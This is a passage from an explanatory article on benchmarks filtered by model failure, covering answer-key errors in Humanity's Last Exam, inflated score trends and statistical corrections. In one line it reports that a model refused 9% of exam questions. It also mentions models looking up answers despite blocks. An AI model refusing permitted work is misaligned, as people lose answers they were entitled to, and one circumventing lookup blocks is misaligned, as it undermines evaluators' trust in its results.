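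In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, gave a much higher figure, saying that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The organisers responded with another review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put expert disagreement at about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which a single reviewer objected, a method they describe as close to FutureHouse's.

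The choice of rule matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Phan and colleagues report several cases in which one reviewer knew of something others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the official answer. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions and each catch 60% of the bad ones. Counting any objection flags 14% of the sound questions and 94% of the bad ones. Requiring a majority flags under 1% of the sound questions but only 65% of the bad ones. So 25% may well be too high and 18% too low. The question writers' right of reply probably lowers the 18% figure further, as they know their questions best but also have an interest in defending them.

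A review of physics questions gives a result similar to the organisers' general estimate. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) selected 99 multi-step, text-only physics questions with short exact answers to study whether models can find errors in written reasoning. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. That suggests an error rate between 10% and 25% for questions of this type, though not necessarily for physics questions with images or multiple-choice options.

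They also dropped 11 questions while labelling the models' solutions, some because the questions were ill-posed or had more than one good answer. One was about metal fatigue, and its answer depends on an assumed maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that uses one million is marked wrong even if its physics is correct.

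### Repairing the benchmark

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It confirmed 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The researchers work at Alibaba, many of them on the team behind the Qwen models.

The 73% figure overstates how much of the benchmark is wrong. A question needed positive evidence of soundness to count as confirmed, and many revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on scores. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so sound questions in other fields could be classed as uncertain.

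The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many errors matter. The table shows results on the text-only questions. "Changed questions" are those with a new problem statement or answer. Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions implies that these questions make up about 26% of the set. That share gives an estimate of each model's score on the unchanged questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised version | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised version | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
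|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

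The revisions raised overall scores by about 8 to 11 points, and scores on the changed questions by 30 to 40. They did not reverse the order of any two models, so the errors had mostly lowered all the models' scores together. This is the result expected from the invented example when every competent model contradicts the wrong keys.

More surprisingly, the last two columns show that after revision every model scores higher on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones, the weakest model by 19 points. The models' scores are also closer together on the changed questions, spanning about nine points compared with 24 on the rest.

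This could be because the wrong keys were concentrated among easy questions. The panel rejected questions that models could answer, but an easy question could pass if its key was wrong, because correct answers didn't match the key. With the key corrected, both strong and weak models can answer it. The unchanged questions also include most of the uncertain ones, and any wrong keys left among those would lower scores.

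The revision may instead have favoured the models. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question eight times, and certain results, such as several strong models failing a question, could trigger another expert review. Models also suggested repairs after seeing earlier models' answers. If experts tended to accept the answer that most models gave, scores on the changed questions would rise and the gaps between models would shrink, and both happened.

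Zhai and colleagues had safeguards against this. Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections, other experts made the final decision, and agreement among models did not count as proof. Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals, so there is no sign that the process favoured Alibaba's own model. The revisions could still favour answers that models in general tend to give. Zhai and colleagues also point out that models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better after the revisions, but that would happen whether the new keys were correct or only matched the answers models tend to give.

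The suspicion could be tested directly by giving a random sample of the changed questions to experts who have not seen any model's answer. If they reached the revised answers as often as the experts who had seen models' answers, the suspicion would be much weaker. Zhai and colleagues report no such comparison. The physics review is some indirect evidence that many of the errors are real, since physicists with a different purpose also rejected about one in six official answers.

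Some corrections are more convincing than others. One medical question concerned the location of damage that causes a complete palsy of the nerve controlling most eye movements. The official answer was the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem. The revised answer, the midbrain, looks like a straightforward correction because the midbrain contains that nerve's nucleus.

A computing question is more debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, and the question is how often the second model accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the formula. A contributor with practical experience might reasonably have meant the original answer. Models that gave the textbook answer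 would have been marked wrong, so the question would have passed the filter. Phan and colleagues say that some questions deliberately draw on hands-on research experience of this sort, which outside reviewers find hard to verify.

Other users have cut the benchmark down instead of repairing it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original benchmark among its legacy evaluations and uses a subset called HLE-Diamond for 10% of its overall index of model ability. The subset has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, but neither its size nor its balance shows that its answer keys are more accurate. Favouring questions that strong models fail would again make wrong keys more common, while favouring questions they often answer correctly would make wrong keys rarer but let the models' own answers shape the test.

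### HellaSwag and SimpleQA

HellaSwag's flaws come from a different kind of filter, which selects wrong endings that a model rates as plausible. Human raters helped remove many that people also found plausible, but *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) still found items with several equally good endings, as well as ungrammatical text and typing errors. When the researchers replaced the questions with meaningless Latin filler, more than 65% of models' choices stayed the same. This suggests that models often choose from the endings alone, which is a problem even for items with valid keys. The researchers released GoldenSwag, a smaller corrected version.

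SimpleQA's estimated error rate was much lower, about 3%, but even a low rate matters more as models improve. If a model failed only 10% of the questions, wrong keys could account for almost a third of its failures. SimpleQA Verified changes the mix of topics as well as addressing incorrect answers, so comparing a model's scores on the two versions can't isolate the effect of the errors.

### How far human checks can go

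A fair defense of selecting on failure is that concentrated errors are also easier to find. In the invented pool, someone who checks only the 300 items that one model failed will see all 20 wrong keys without reading the other 720 items. If the checker removes 90% of the items with wrong keys, two remain among 282 items, or 0.7%, compared with 2% in the source pool.

Adversarial NLI supports this reply, because a linguist later disputed few of the labels that had passed its human checks. Selecting items that models fail therefore does not inevitably produce error rates as high as those in Humanity's Last Exam. One would expect such rates from strict selection followed by checks too brief for the material.

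Human checks work less well when the checkers struggle with the items. Suppose they also reject 5% of the sound easy items and 30% of the sound hard ones because they can't reproduce the official answer. The 210 hard items then fall to 147, and hard items make up 68% of the benchmark instead of 75%. Adding reviewers and letting question authors respond can save some of these items, at a higher cost per question, but more generalists won't help when an item depends on a decades-old paper that only a specialist knows.

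### Skills that drop out of the benchmark

A filtered set can also mislead when every key is correct, because it may no longer cover the task. Bowman and Dahl argue that a reading test, for example, should cover the full range of skills that reading requires. Adversarial filtering can systematically remove items that test skills the reference model has mastered, because the model makes few mistakes on them. They add that any model that makes mistakes would look hopeless on a test made up only of the items it got wrong.

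The original invented pool, without the 20 wrong keys, shows what this conceals. Suppose 200 of the 700 easy items test negation, and the reference model never fails them. It still fails 10% of the other 500 easy items and 70% of the 300 hard ones, so the filter keeps about 50 easy and 210 hard items, none of which test negation. Two new models match the reference model on everything else, but one always gets negation right and the other always gets it wrong.

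| | Source pool | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| New model that handles negation | 74% | 42% |
| New model that always fails negation | 54% | 42% |

The filter has hidden a 20-point difference. Running the second model more times or adding sound items of the same kinds would not reveal it.

Filtering left MMLU-Pro with fewer than half of the original MMLU questions in business, history and psychology, so if a model became worse at those subjects, its score would drop less than it would have on MMLU.

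A skill that every current model has mastered often does not need testing in models built in similar ways. But dropping its items assumes that future models will have the skill too, and the filtered set can't be used to check that assumption. *Humanity's First Exam* gives some reason for caution, because it found that leading models that can answer expert questions still fail some elementary ones.

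A better defence of filtering is that it reduces the amount of test data needed, and Bowman and Dahl themselves supply the argument. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but they estimate that detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as much data. A benchmark that covers every skill in natural proportions therefore has to be very large once models are good. Bowman and Dahl would accept that size for regular testing and use adversarial methods in occasional competitions, in which people compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each system gets wrong.

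Cleaning a benchmark can also narrow its content. In HLE-Verified, Zhai and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject the answers to roughly three quarters of the engineering and humanities questions that did not pass the first check. Dropping all 689 uncertain questions to get a more reliable test would also remove many questions in those fields and shift the benchmark towards subjects in which experts can settle an answer.

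## What a rising score on a filtered benchmark shows

If a benchmark kept only items that some model failed, a plot of its best score over time can start too low and then climb too steeply. People often treat the slope of such a plot as the pace of AI progress, so they can overestimate that pace.

A reference model that fails the same items on every run scores 0% on the set filtered against it. In the invented pool, an equally able successor that fails partly different items scores 45% on that set. A chart of filtered scores would therefore show a 45-point rise even though ability had not improved.

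Now suppose a third model really is better, failing 2% of the easy items and 35% of the hard ones.

| | Source pool | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, with fixed failures | 72% | 0% |
| Equally able successor | 72% | 45% |
| Better model | 88% | 73% |

The better model's gain over the successor is real, but it looks much larger on the filtered set than on the source pool because the filtered set has a larger share of hard items. The model gains 8 points on easy items and 35 on hard ones. Hard items make up 30% of the source pool, so the gain there is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 35 ≈ 16 points. They make up 75% of the filtered set, so the gain there is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 35 ≈ 28 points.

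The slope can also be too shallow. If a new model cut its errors on the easy items to 2% but still failed 70% of the hard ones, its score would rise by almost 6 points on the source pool and only 2 on the filtered set.

### Why the curve bends

The relation between the two scores is simple arithmetic. Let S be a model's score on the source pool, D its accuracy on the items that the filter deleted, and k the share of items that the filter kept. Then

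score on the filtered set = (S − (1 − k)D) / k.

When a weak model improves, many of its new right answers are on deleted items, so they don't raise its score on the filtered set. Once a model gets practically all the deleted items right, D, its accuracy on those items, can barely rise. Each further point on the source pool then corresponds to about 1/k points on the filtered set, where k is the fraction of items the filter kept. If the filter kept a tenth of the items, a one-point gain on the source pool corresponds to a ten-point gain on the filtered set.

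The one-parameter formula shows the bend in the invented pool when no model has weaknesses of its own:

| Ability | Source pool | Filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 22% | 9% |
| −2 | 40% | 18% |
| −1 | 58% | 29% |
| 0 (the reference model's level) | 72% | 45% |
| 1 | 83% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% |

The source pool shows twice as much progress as the filtered set between the first and second rows, but about half as much between the fifth and sixth.

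Filtering out easy questions widens the gaps between models in the same way. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, Artificial Analysis (2026) says it left 30 of them out of its index because seven frontier models solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models can also solve the 30 easier questions, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points.

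### The bent trend in ImageNet-A

The clearest real case comes from image recognition. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared many classifiers' scores on ImageNet-A with their scores on ordinary ImageNet. Classifiers up to about ResNet-50's level did very badly on ImageNet-A, whatever their ordinary score. Above that level, each further point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

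Selection makes a steep slope almost unavoidable, so a gain of eight points on the filtered test for each point on the ordinary one need not indicate a breakthrough. Suppose a reference model gets 90% of ordinary images right and, by construction, none of the filtered ones. Later models can then gain at most 10 points on the ordinary test and 100 on the filtered one. If they eventually score 100% on both, the slope must average ten.

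The bend is sharper than in the table above for two reasons. First, the reference model scores zero instead of 45%, and similar classifiers probably share many of its weaknesses. Second, guessing among so many categories gains little, so weak classifiers stay close to zero. Some of the bend may not come from the filter, because ImageNet-A's photographs are new and were not taken from ordinary ImageNet.

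*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis with a chapter on ImageNet-A, concludes that improvements in architecture can make classifiers much more robust. That may be right, but any classifier that is more accurate on ordinary images would also show a large gain on ImageNet-A. Stronger evidence for a design would be a higher ImageNet-A score than other classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary images.

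### Is there a bend for language models?

Nobody appears to have published an equally clear curve for language models. Plotting one would require scores on both the source pool and the filtered set, for many models weaker than the reference model and many stronger ones.

Ovcharov's Ukrainian examination comes fairly close. When both models are shown only the answer options, GPT-5.6's estimated score on all questions is 21 points higher than DeepSeek R1's, and its score on the kept questions is 26 points higher. The slope is about 1.2, which is in the expected direction but modest. No model in that comparison was clearly weaker than the reference model.

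OpenTWBench offers a more tempting comparison. Besides its filtered questions about everyday life in Taiwan, the project publishes a large set of national examination questions that nobody selected by model failure. Huang and colleagues report scores on both:

| Model | Examination questions | Everyday questions, before filtering | Everyday questions, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.7% | 70.1% | 53.1% |
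| Nemotron-Super-120B | 76.0% | 70.9% | 54.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 69.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82.1% | 73.9% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 83.4% | 83.9% | 74.6% |

Scores on the filtered questions (last column) don't rise steadily with examination scores (first column). Ten extra points on the examination come with no gain on the filtered questions, and the next six come with a gain of about 20. Most of this unevenness was there before filtering, since the middle column shows the same pattern. The models differ in how much they know about everyday Taiwan, which examination scores don't capture well. The filter only widened the differences in score, by a factor of 2,665/1,696, or about 1.6.

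The arithmetic of the bend applies to language models as much as to classifiers. How sharp it is on real benchmarks remains unmeasured.

### Humanity's Last Exam, from 3% to over 50%

Among benchmarks built from questions that models failed, Humanity's Last Exam has the most closely watched scores over time. Different testers report these scores, and the largest avoidable mistake in comparing them is mixing runs where the model could use tools, such as web search and code, with runs where it could not.

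| Results from | Model | Without tools | With tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | – | All |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – | All |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | – | Text only |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.2% | – | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | Not stated |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | Not stated |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 53.0% | Not stated |
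| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | Not stated |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | – | Text only |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 54.9% | – | Text only |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 70.0% | All |

The first three rows are the organisers' launch results. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 come from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, which collects published results. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from its system card, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks (Anthropic, 2026). Both scores for Mythos Preview come from Hugo Bowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for that model. The results for Fable 5 and Opus 5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, and the months come from Anthropic's system cards for the two models. The last row is a figure from Moonshot, Kimi's developer, as listed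 in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

The like-for-like rise without tools, starting from o1, is 47 or 48 points. That is much smaller than the 67-point difference between the lowest score, 2.7%, and the highest, 70%. Tools added about 20 points for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and 8 for Mythos Preview.

According to Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, existing leaderboards mostly leave out tools and often mix scores on the full set with scores on the text questions. Mixing the scores is probably a minor problem. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which uses all 2,500 questions, the best of 55 entries scored 54.8%, very close to the best score Artificial Analysis measured on the 2,158 text questions.

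A model with tools can also look up answers, because the questions have been public since early 2025. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. It then had Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the model had looked up an answer, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. An improved check of this kind found three more cases in Opus 4.6's own run, which lowered its score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The correction is small, but the check may have missed other lookups.

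### How much of that rise could be an artifact?

The false starting point can explain little of the rise in scores. The curve begins at the panel models' second scores, not at zero, and models outside the panel began within a few points of those scores. On the text questions, the score rises 48 points from o1, which was on the panel, to Fable 5 (7.8% to 55.5%). The rise to Fable 5 is 47 points from DeepSeek-R1 and 42 from o3-mini, neither of which was on the panel. Even the larger difference, 6 points, is only about an eighth of the 48-point rise, and part of it is due to o3-mini's strength in mathematics.

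The slope is harder to assess, because nobody has run the new models on the questions that the panel answered correctly. The one-parameter formula at least shows how much could be at stake. If all questions on a test were equally hard, going from 7.8% to 55.5% would take a gain in ability of 2.7. The same gain would look very different elsewhere:

| Score at the start | Score after the same gain in ability | Rise |
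|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 55.5% | 48 points |
| 50% | 94% | 44 points |
| 72% | 97% | 25 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The models learned to answer about half of a set of questions that nearly every model had answered incorrectly in early 2025. But a 48-point gain on this exam is not five times as much progress as a 9-point gain on an easier one, even though a chart with both lines on the same axis can make it look that way.

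Answer-key errors, by contrast, can make a score understate a model's ability. If the organisers' estimate of 15.4% is right and every disputed answer is wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%. Fable 5, which scored 55.5%, would then have answered up to 66% of the sound questions correctly. The true figure is lower if it sometimes matched a wrong key. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 70% with tools would correspond to up to 83%. Scores should therefore level off somewhere in the eighties, and people could easily mistake that for a limit on what models can do.

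Scores without tools already look flat from April to July 2026, at 56.8%, 55.5% and 54.9%, but they are too far below 85% for wrong answer keys to be the main cause. The three results differ in who ran the test and who graded the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions, and in Artificial Analysis' run an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, according to its system card, so there is no reason to expect it to score higher.

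Newer models have done better on HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question version that Artificial Analysis now uses. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% and Fable 5.1 scores 60%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the questions are a different selection. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37% on HLE-Diamond, 33 points below the score its developer reports for the full exam with tools.

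HLE-Rolling, the organisers' successor to the original benchmark, has the same problem. According to Scale Labs, the organisers corrected questions for the September 2026 version and also replaced some easy ones with harder ones from their private set. They intend it for use once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. Replacing easy questions is another round of selection, and it would lower an unchanged model's score. A curve that switches from the original to HLE-Rolling would show a drop or slowdown because the questions changed.

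The published numbers can't rule out memorisation as an explanation for the rise. Models trained after January 2025 may have seen the questions and answers. The organisers' private set could reveal this, but Scale Labs does not report any model's accuracy on it. If recent models did much worse on the private questions than on equally hard public ones, part of the rise would have to be attributed to memorisation.

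People also track the models' confidence on this exam. The models report a confidence level for each answer, and the calibration error measures roughly how far that confidence is from their actual accuracy. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, the error is 89 points for the lowest-scoring entry and 39 for the highest. Higher accuracy could produce almost all of this fall without any improvement in the confidence estimates. A model that always reported 93% confidence would have an error of about 90 points at 3% accuracy and 38 at 55%. The second-ranked entry is more impressive because it scores 46.5% with a calibration error of 20, which it could not have achieved with such high confidence throughout.

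### Six weeks at the passing margin

OpenTWBench shows how quickly a statement about difficulty can go out of date. Its panel members scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the filtered questions, a range Huang and colleagues call the passing margin. They fixed the selection on August 24, 2026. By October 14, the public leaderboard had 108 models. Only 29 scored within the passing margin, 57 scored below it, and 22 scored above it, with a top score of 91.6%.

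Huang and colleagues conclude that such a benchmark has two lifetimes. They estimate that its calibration lifetime, the period in which a stated range of scores remains true of current models, is about six weeks. They expect the items to distinguish between models for much longer, a period they call the discriminative lifetime. At the time of writing, scores still ranged over 91 points. About 25 of those points reflected whether a model wrote its answer in the required format, and the other 66 reflected differences among models that all did.

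The distinction is useful, but neither length is well established. The panel contained only open-weight models, while Google's Gemini models hold the top three places on the leaderboard. If any of the proprietary models that beat the band were already available in August, the band never described the frontier, and the six weeks partly reflect how long it took to test them. The discriminative lifetime was still running at seven weeks when the paper appeared, so its full length is unknown.

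A wide spread of scores over the whole leaderboard is also little evidence that the benchmark can separate the top models, which people most want to compare. Eight models scored between 85% and 91.6%. With 1,696 questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the benchmark can distinguish the first of these models from the eighth, but often not from the second.

Humanity's Last Exam has remained useful for telling models apart for much longer. More than a year and a half after its launch, scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard still ranged from 2.7% to 54.8%. The claim that models score below 10% on it was out of date almost at once, since o3-mini scored 13.4% in the launch results.

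A score such as 60% on a filtered benchmark has no fixed meaning, but a comparison of two models on the same filtered items can stay informative for years. It shows how the models differ on those items, although filtering widens the gaps between their scores.

### Low launch scores and lasting gaps

Conversely, a score of 3% does not show that models are far from expert ability and will remain so. Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam with the claim that low accuracy shows a significant gap between models and human experts.

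This claim is partly right, since Grok 2 scored only 3.0% even though it wasn't used to select the questions. But the score can't show how common such hard questions are, because the organisers rejected questions that models could answer. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design.

The human side of the comparison is also unclear. Each question's author claims to know its answer, but Phan and colleagues give no score for a person who sat the whole exam. A specialist in Biblical Hebrew would presumably do badly on the questions about hummingbird bones. The gap is therefore between one model and about a thousand specialists, each answering in their own field. That is a reasonable standard for a machine, although no single expert has that range of knowledge.

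A score near zero also doesn't show how far the questions are beyond a model's ability. In the one-parameter formula, a model has a 3% chance on items 3.5 above its ability and a 0.1% chance on items 6.9 above it, so it would have to improve about twice as much to reach 50% on the second set. On a real exam, guessing can hide this difference. A model that guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and left the rest blank could score nearly 5%, more than GPT-4o did.

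The organisers did not expect the gap to last, and wrote in the same paper that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.2% without tools in the February 2026 results, and the first score above 50% in the table dates from April. The forecast was somewhat early, but much more accurate than treating the 3% score as a sign of a lasting barrier.

The older impression persists partly because of publication delays. *Nature* received its version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in May 2025 and published it in late January 2026. The abstract still reports that the best models have low accuracy, but in the following month's results, two open-weight models scored just over 50% with tools.

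HellaSwag is an earlier example. The 2019 estimate that models would need a billion GPU-hours to reach human level on it assumed that algorithms would not improve, but they have improved since.

A low score on a filtered benchmark would be better evidence of a lasting gap if it stayed low while the same models improved on unfiltered questions of the same kind. Nobody can have that evidence when the benchmark is first released.

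## Ways to select hard items without favouring or punishing particular models

A benchmark builder can avoid much of this distortion. Bad luck in the reference model's answers, weaknesses specific to that model, wrong answer keys and missing easy items each need a different remedy. Some remedies change which items the builder selects, and others change how people calculate scores.

### Repeated runs and broader panels

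Running the reference model several times before counting an item as failed removes the items it missed through bad luck. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) counted a mathematics problem as unsolved only if a model failed it 1,024 times. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being counted as unsolved under that rule, but one that it solves once in a thousand tries has a 36% chance.

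The project ran 21 open models on 184 candidate problems, collecting about four million answers, and used more than 20,000 hours of GPU time. Of these problems, 181 were failed by at least one model and 41 by all 11 base models, which are the usual starting points for further training.

Running a model repeatedly does not stop its particular weaknesses from affecting which items are selected. Before the main test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B failed to solve in 16 attempts. Eight of the 11 base models are also Qwen models or built on them, so the set of 41 may partly reflect what those models have in common.

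Repeated testing also doesn't rule out mechanical failures, which can recur even when a model has the mathematical skill an item requires. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list grading programs that rejected "C" because the expected answer was "C)1000", or that read a model's first answer and ignored its correction. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics platform MathArena, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly on one set of problems because it often reached its output limit.

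Another option, which takes less compute, is to record the number of failures and let users choose the cut-off. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) gave five models five attempts each at 607 olympiad-style problems, about 15,000 answers in total, and stored a count from 0 to 5 for each model and problem.

Filtering with a panel of models from several developers removes many items that are hard for only one model or family, but it doesn't make a benchmark hard for more capable models. Ovcharov concludes that no version of the single-model filter in the Ukrainian study ensured that the questions would be hard for a better model, and a panel of equally weak models would probably have the same problem.

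A strict panel also leaves few items, and a larger share of them have wrong answer keys. MathArena's Apex set has only 12 problems, which *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as 2025 competition problems that the leading models of the time could not solve. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that selecting such problems made it more likely that an unsolved one was flawed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues addressed this by keeping a problem only if o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reached the official answer within two attempts. Their check should remove most wrong keys, but it also removes any problem too hard for both models and favours those two models in any later test on the set.

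### Scoring each model on items that others chose

A builder can keep the panel and still treat its members fairly by scoring each member only on items that the others selected. Suppose seven equally able models form a panel for the invented pool, and the filter keeps any item that at least one of them fails. On their recorded answers, panel members score 58% on the filtered set, while an equally able newcomer scores 63%. A member scored only on items that the other six selected gets 61%. This is still two points below the newcomer's score because filtering with six models keeps fewer easy items than filtering with seven.

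Leaving out a whole model family at a time also removes the influence of closely related models, which OpenTWBench's leave-one-out test did not do. Both versions can use existing results, without new model runs. But panel members are then scored on slightly different sets of items, and the method does not fix wrong answer keys or the lack of easy items.

Outsiders can make these calculations only if the builder publishes each model's result on each item. Huang and colleagues publish OpenTWBench's panel, selection rule, date and a difficulty figure for every item. They also flag the leaderboard score of gpt-oss-120b, because that model drafted the questions. AIMS's *MathArena*, a page in Stanford's measurement database, provides results for 1,734 items and 104 test-takers. Publication lets other people measure the distortion, though it doesn't remove it, and see when a claim about "current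 models" is out of date. The main drawback is that published questions can end up in training data. A table of results without the question text would avoid that and still be enough to recalculate scores.

Builders should also publish the prompts. Huang and colleagues found that a single placeholder character in a prompt's example put one model last on a benchmark, with a score of 58.2%. With the character corrected, it came first with 83.9%. At least 61% of the items it failed under the faulty prompt were therefore ones it got right under the corrected prompt, so a filter based on the faulty run would have selected mostly items that the model failed because of the prompt.

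### Weighting items by their chance of selection

Keeping some of the items that the reference model passed makes a much stronger correction possible. In the invented pool, the reference model fails 280 items and passes 720. Suppose the builder keeps all 280 failed items and a random tenth of the passed ones, then counts each of those 72 items ten times. A new, equally able model should do as follows:

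| | Items kept | Expected right | Weight | Weighted items | Weighted right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model failed | 280 | 126 | 1 | 280 | 126 |
| Reference model passed | 72 | 59.4 | 10 | 720 | 594 |
| Total | 352 | 185.4 | – | 1,000 | 720 |

The weighted score is 72%, the same as on the source pool. The 280 failed items alone give 45%, and all 352 items without weights give 53%. In general, if item i had a chance πᵢ of entering the benchmark, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate for a source pool of N items is

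(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the items in the benchmark. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) credits this inverse-probability weighting to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

The method also removes the own-model penalty. On its recorded answers, the reference model gets all 280 failed items wrong and the other 72 right, which again gives a weighted score of 720 out of 1,000. The same weights restore the expected joint failure rate of two other models to 15.4% and their error correlation to 0.375. If the pool had 20 extra items with wrong answer keys, they would remain, but they would carry 2% of the weight in the score, as in the source pool.

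This design makes the new model's score less precise, because each of the 72 sampled items stands for ten and an unlucky sample can shift the score considerably. The weighted score has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, compared with a little over 2 for a simple random sample of 352 items. Neyman allocation, which takes items from each group in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the spread of results within it, would choose about 119 failed items and 233 passed ones. Keeping all the failed items makes sense only if people also want to compare strong models on them.

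Research on active testing addresses a similar problem, in which someone has many unlabelled items but can label only a few. *Active Testing* (2021) points out that choosing the items a model is least certain about will probably overstate its error rate, especially if the model is overconfident, and offers a way to correct the estimate. Choosing which items to label can itself take a lot of computation. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to training a surrogate (a stand-in for the model under test) and running both models on the candidates, and proposes ways to reduce the computation.

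Weighting cannot correct for the absence of items that had no chance of selection, because the formula would divide by zero. If a benchmark contains only the 280 failed items and a model gets 126 of them right, its score on the source pool could be anywhere from 12.6% to 84.6%, depending on how it does on the missing 720. Weighting also can't be used when people write questions until a model fails, because nobody knows how likely a writer was to come up with any particular question.

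### Accuracy as a curve over difficulty

A different calculation appears to get around this limit. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, a paper from the 2023 ECAI conference, propose reporting accuracy separately at each level of difficulty. If p(h) is the share of items with difficulty h and R(h) is the model's accuracy on them, then

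overall accuracy = Σ p(h) × R(h).

On the 280 failed items, a new model of the same ability gets 63 of 70 easy items right (90%) and 63 of 210 hard ones (30%). Applying those two rates to the source pool's mix of 70% easy and 30% hard items gives 72% again, without using any passed items.

This works only if the items that remain at each level are typical of the ones the filter removed. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues call a benchmark "recoverable" when this is true. The condition does not hold for a reference model that always fails the same items, since its curve on the filtered set is zero at both levels. It also does not hold in the earlier case where 200 easy items test negation and the filter removes them all. For a model that cannot handle negation, the curve then gives 72%, while the true score is 54%.

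Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the idea with two kinds of neural network on three sets of images. They took each image's difficulty from the average error of many earlier models, then made the test sets harder by adding more of the hardest images or by also removing many of the easiest. One network scored 69.1% on a harder version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 76.7% on the original, for which the curve predicted 76.4%. All 12 predictions of this kind were within 0.8 points of the measured score. When the researchers also balanced the number of hard images from each category, the largest error was 3.8 points.

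These results are good, but the test case was favourable. The researchers selected images using a difficulty measure based on many models, while a typical filter uses the failures of one model or a small panel. Language benchmarks may also behave differently. The method needs results on the items from a population of older models, although models that developers tried and discarded would do. If a filter removes every item at some level, the curve has a gap there, and any overall figure depends on a guess about the missing results.

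Even so, a curve is more informative than a single score. If a new model improves on hard items and gets worse on easy ones, the average may show neither change. For a single number, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues suggest the area under the curve, which weights every difficulty level equally. In the invented pool, the area would be 60%, halfway between 90% and 30%, with either item set.

### Items near each model's own limit

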